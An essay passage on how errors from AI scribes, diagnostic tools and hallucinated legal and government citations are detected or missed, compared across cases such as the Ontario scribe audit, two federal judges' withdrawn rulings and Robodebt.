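The source for a clinical note is the conversation. Many products delete the recording after a while to protect privacy, leaving only the doctor's and patient's memories. Even when the recordings are kept, a doctor who sees 20 patients for 15 minutes each would need another five hours to listen to them all. Memory is a poor substitute after that many appointments. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who don't recognise their own notes.

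In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations included scripts written by the researchers and role-plays with actors, and no real patient's care depended on the notes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models then rejected every suspected error it could reasonably refute. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations that supposedly took place during telephone calls. In one call the doctor said an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash.

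Access to patient records, which the products lacked, would have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. The figure also depends heavily on the standard the reviewers apply. When the researchers replaced their strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors that the same model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a missing detail matters, but not about whether a cited case exists.

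Doctors also make mistakes without AI. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of AI notes had no significant errors, though a few could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians judged their own notes, so the study would have missed errors they overlooked.

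### Ontario's approved scribes

Supply Ontario, which buys goods and services for the province's public bodies, had evidence of AI scribes' errors before it approved them. It gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved products made mistakes. Nine invented content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

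These results hardly affected the outcome, because accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 available points, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 159. Bidders needed 371 points to pass and had no minimum score for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still pass. Two recordings are too few to estimate any product's error rate, but enough to justify more testing.

Supply Ontario rejected Auditor General Shelley Spence's advice to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to explore whether future products could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note. CP24 (2026) reported that Spence noticed her own doctor using an AI scribe at a recent appointment and asked for someone to check the notes.

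Doctors quoted in a JMIR article on the audit say that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the note, but there is reason to doubt that physicians reliably catch errors. Raj Ratwani, who runs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it (Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026)). A confirmation button would record that those physicians had reviewed the draft, but would not make them better at finding errors.

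Patients have a stronger motive to check, and in the United States they can usually read their notes online. Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, and reported in 2020 that about a fifth had found what they considered a mistake, which about 40% of that group thought was serious. The notes were written before AI scribes were common, but patients could catch a scribe's errors in the same way. Those least likely to read their notes, such as patients who are very ill or don't read English well, would get less protection.

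### What reaches an incident report

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the feedback that doctors at UCSF sent through an AI scribe's app. The doctors had used the scribe for 50,123 visits and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. In total, 390 comments related to safety, and 72 of those were about medication errors.

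Nobody can work out an error rate from these numbers. If a tenth of the notes had contained an error worth reporting, the 390 comments would cover fewer than 8% of those roughly 5,000 notes. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct an error without telling anyone. This protects the patient, but the developer and the hospital learn nothing from it.

Formal reporting systems also miss problems that users notice. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, found that they preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about incidents rather than use official channels. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives a hypothetical example in which emergency doctors find a tool useless and ignore it. They have no reason to report it as faulty, so the regulator never hears about it.

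When staff do file a report, they may not know that AI was involved. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's programme for evaluating AI, said at the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to an incident. A wrong dose looks the same whether a doctor or an AI scribe recorded it. Duke is adding a box to its reporting form that staff can tick if an algorithm was involved, and MedStar has a similar option. Ratwani called MedStar's "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else.

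*From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports also record the product's version, its output, what the user did next and, where possible, how often people used the product, so that a hospital could estimate an error rate.

An error in a signed note may spread. Klang (2026) observes that other people and programs copy, summarise and code the note, and that other AI tools read it. A later doctor who finds the same wrong drug in three places may take the repetition as confirmation, although all three entries came from one bad draft.

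### Diagnosis and ECRI's ranking

When a doctor makes an AI-assisted diagnosis, there is often nothing to check it against. If software marks a harmless spot as cancer, a biopsy can reveal the error. But if the software and the doctor both consider a scan clear, nobody orders the test that would prove them wrong. If a tumour is found a year later, it may be hard to tell whether they missed it or it was not yet visible. Hospitals are therefore more likely to learn about false alarms than about missed disease, which is usually more dangerous.

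ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten concerns for 2026 (ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*). A panel judged each candidate on how severe, frequent and widespread the harm could be, how much pressure it would put on an organisation, and how hard it was to recognise or address (Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026)). AI in diagnosis presumably scored high for being hard to recognise.

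According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*, ECRI cited American Medical Association surveys in which the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. It also cited studies that found that models missed critical conditions and that clinicians became less vigilant when they relied on AI. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* advises organisations to document when AI informs a diagnosis.

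The ranking is an expert judgement about risk and doesn't mean that AI injured more patients than anything else on the list, which nobody could establish from current reports. ECRI's list includes two probable reasons: the failure to recognise and report harm, in fifth place, and a culture of blame, in eighth. ECRI also blames overly complicated reporting systems, according to TechTarget. In 2024 ECRI bought a company that advises hospitals on just culture, so it has a commercial interest in the problem of blame. But fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, because most doctors at UCSF didn't comment on software that somebody else had made, even though they could do so in the app.

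Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that under English law a patient who suspects an error must prove that the doctor fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. Doctors are usually not liable if they followed a logically defensible practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The hospital holds most of the evidence, and the patient may not know that it used AI.

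Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a hospital that fails to keep or disclose information under its control. A hospital that expected this would have a reason to store the AI's output and record what the doctor did with it. Without such records, a patient would face the same gaps in evidence as the inspectors in the West Midlands case.

### People who go to court without a lawyer

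Pfefferkorn left self-represented litigants out of her study of lawyers, but she counted their cases. By October 2025, Charlotin's database had 160 American cases in which self-represented litigants had filed hallucinated material, compared with 114 involving lawyers.

False citations from self-represented litigants are as easy to check as those from lawyers, and judges can punish the litigants too. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that 22 of the 24 cases in Jonathan Karlen's brief were fictitious. It dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. Karlen said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than 1% of what a lawyer would normally cost.

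His explanation shows why penalties have little effect on people in his position. Most have no right to a free lawyer in a civil case, and the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between using a chatbot and filing nothing, whereas a lawyer whom a judge orders to stop using ChatGPT can go back to Westlaw.

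Courts have fewer ways to penalise self-represented litigants, who have no licence to lose, no employer to notify and no professional training to repeat. A fine may be impossible to collect from someone who couldn't afford a lawyer, which leaves the opponent paying for the wasted work. Judges can dismiss the case, or require someone who keeps filing baseless documents to get permission before filing more. But dismissal may end a valid claim because the litigant argued it badly, and the next self-represented litigant won't learn from it, having probably never heard of the case.

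### Judges who signed false rulings

Demir mentions that documented cases of AI error now include judges' own orders. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings within days of each other. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to him that the ruling contained invented quotations and gave the wrong outcome for three cases, and Neals withdrew it the next day.

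In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the record. Wingate issued a corrected order and removed the original from the public docket. When the state asked for an explanation, he called the mistakes clerical and did not explain further.

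The explanation came in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask both judges whether they had used AI. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each office had issued its draft before the usual checks.

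Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put into writing the ban on AI that he had previously given to staff orally. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and wants printed copies of all cited cases attached to it. Both changes are sensible, and Wingate's resembles what courts demand of lawyers.

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July, about a week after the two withdrawals. The guidance allows judges and staff to use AI, warns them against delegating decisions to it, and advises them to check everything it produces. A task force had been preparing the guidance since early in the year, so the two rulings probably didn't cause it. Each court can set its own policy.

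There seems to be no public record of discipline against either judge. A lawyer who filed the same text could have faced a fine or a referral to the bar. Federal judges are harder to punish, partly to protect them from political pressure. Only Congress can remove them, and the complaints procedure excludes complaints directly about the merits of a ruling. That protection is valuable, but a judge's false citation can do more damage than a lawyer's. Lawyers in another case had cited Neals's ruling before he withdrew it.

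### The report on children's health

In May 2025 a commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, published a report on chronic disease in children, which contained more than 500 citations. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies didn't seem to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as the lead author of one, said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web links in the references contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools.

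The White House press secretary spoke of "formatting issues". The health department said that it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the report's substance was unchanged. It didn't confirm that anyone had used AI. Officials replaced the false references, and in September the commission published a strategy that built on the report.

After removing false references from its Australian report, Deloitte also insisted that its findings stood. But its client could ask for money back, and other government departments could stop hiring it. In the American case, the government commissioned the report, wrote it and judged whether the errors mattered. The report listed the commission's members but not the people who drafted it, so nobody had to explain how the studies got in.

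Readers had almost no way to force a correction. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, people affected by inaccurate federal information can ask the agency to correct it, but the agency decides whether to do so. In a 2006 dispute over government advice on salt, a federal appeals court ruled that the law gives no one an enforceable right to accurate information. Parents whose children's care changes because of a badly supported claim would also struggle to trace the harm to a footnote.

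Journalists got the references changed within days by showing that studies didn't exist, but they couldn't make officials re-examine the conclusions those studies had been cited to support.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no generative AI, shows how long a government can rely on a faulty automated system despite repeated warnings. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held mostly annual figures. When people didn't supply more detail, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

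Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. The system would spread that income over all 26 fortnights of the year and calculate a debt as if the student had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when the student had earned nothing in those fortnights. To disprove the debt, the student might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

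Warnings began before the scheme did:

- In December 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that calculating debts in this way might not be consistent with the law. Ministers nevertheless approved the scheme in 2015, after officials had told them that no change in the law was necessary.
- By early 2017 many recipients had complained publicly, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, had raised her concerns with the head of the department that ran the scheme.
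- In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. He is also the academic whose article Deloitte later miscited. The government didn't appeal, which would have led to a public ruling at a higher level, and continued to use averages for other people.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

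The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017, but didn't settle whether it was legal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

A court case finally stopped the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The government cancelled her debt too, but it had taken her tax refund and still owed her interest, which helped the case continue. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was invalid.

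Almost five years had passed since the first legal advice. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

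In principle, recipients could check the debt against their payslips and had good reason to, and a tribunal could cancel it. But each successful complaint removed only one debt and left the calculation in place. The people who could have changed the calculation expected it to save money, and they had advice on file that they didn't want to test. No individual had signed the letters demanding payment, and ministers and officials later disagreed about who had known what.

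### Comparing the cases

The scores in this table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Case | Source | Motive to check | Named person | Power to act | Complainant | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' filings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Penalties and new rules |
| Consulting (Deloitte) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partial refund, partner left |
| Policing (West Midlands) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chief retired, inquiries, Copilot suspended |
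| Scientific publishing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Some rejections and bans |
| Clinical notes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly private corrections |
| AI-assisted diagnosis | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | General guidance |
| Self-represented litigants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Case-by-case penalties |
| Judges' orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Orders withdrawn, new office procedures |
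| Children's health report | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | References replaced |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Scheme ended after four years |

A false reference in a scientific paper rarely hurts anyone in particular, so there is usually no one to complain. Zhao and colleagues found that invented papers tend to be attributed to prominent scholars. Those scholars gain a citation, if anything, so few have a reason to object.

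Providing a source isn't enough to ensure that errors are corrected. Anyone could check the references in the children's health report, and most false references in preprints remain in the published paper. A way to complain isn't enough either if each complaint affects only one person, as recipients of Robodebt letters discovered.

The scheme doesn't explain why outcomes differ between self-represented litigants and judges. Their rows have the same scores, and the courts can catch both groups' errors quickly. Yet both judges changed how their offices work, while penalties for self-represented litigants seem to change little beyond the case at hand. Power over the individual can't explain this, since a judge is harder to punish than a litigant.

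The most likely explanation is that judges keep producing the same kind of work. Wingate's office will issue hundreds more orders with largely the same staff, so a new procedure can improve later orders. Most people who represent themselves do it only once or twice, so what they learn rarely helps in later cases. Correction therefore also needs someone who will still be there for the next case and can change how people handle it.

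The court's filing office could catch invented citations in briefs from self-represented litigants. It receives every brief, including those from people who have never heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, and could run the citations through a checker before the other side has to respond. Checkers often flag real cases by mistake, so the office would have to ask the litigant about a flagged citation rather than reject the brief. The companies that make the chatbots are also involved in every such case, but a tenant who has been given an invented precedent has no practical way to make them change anything.
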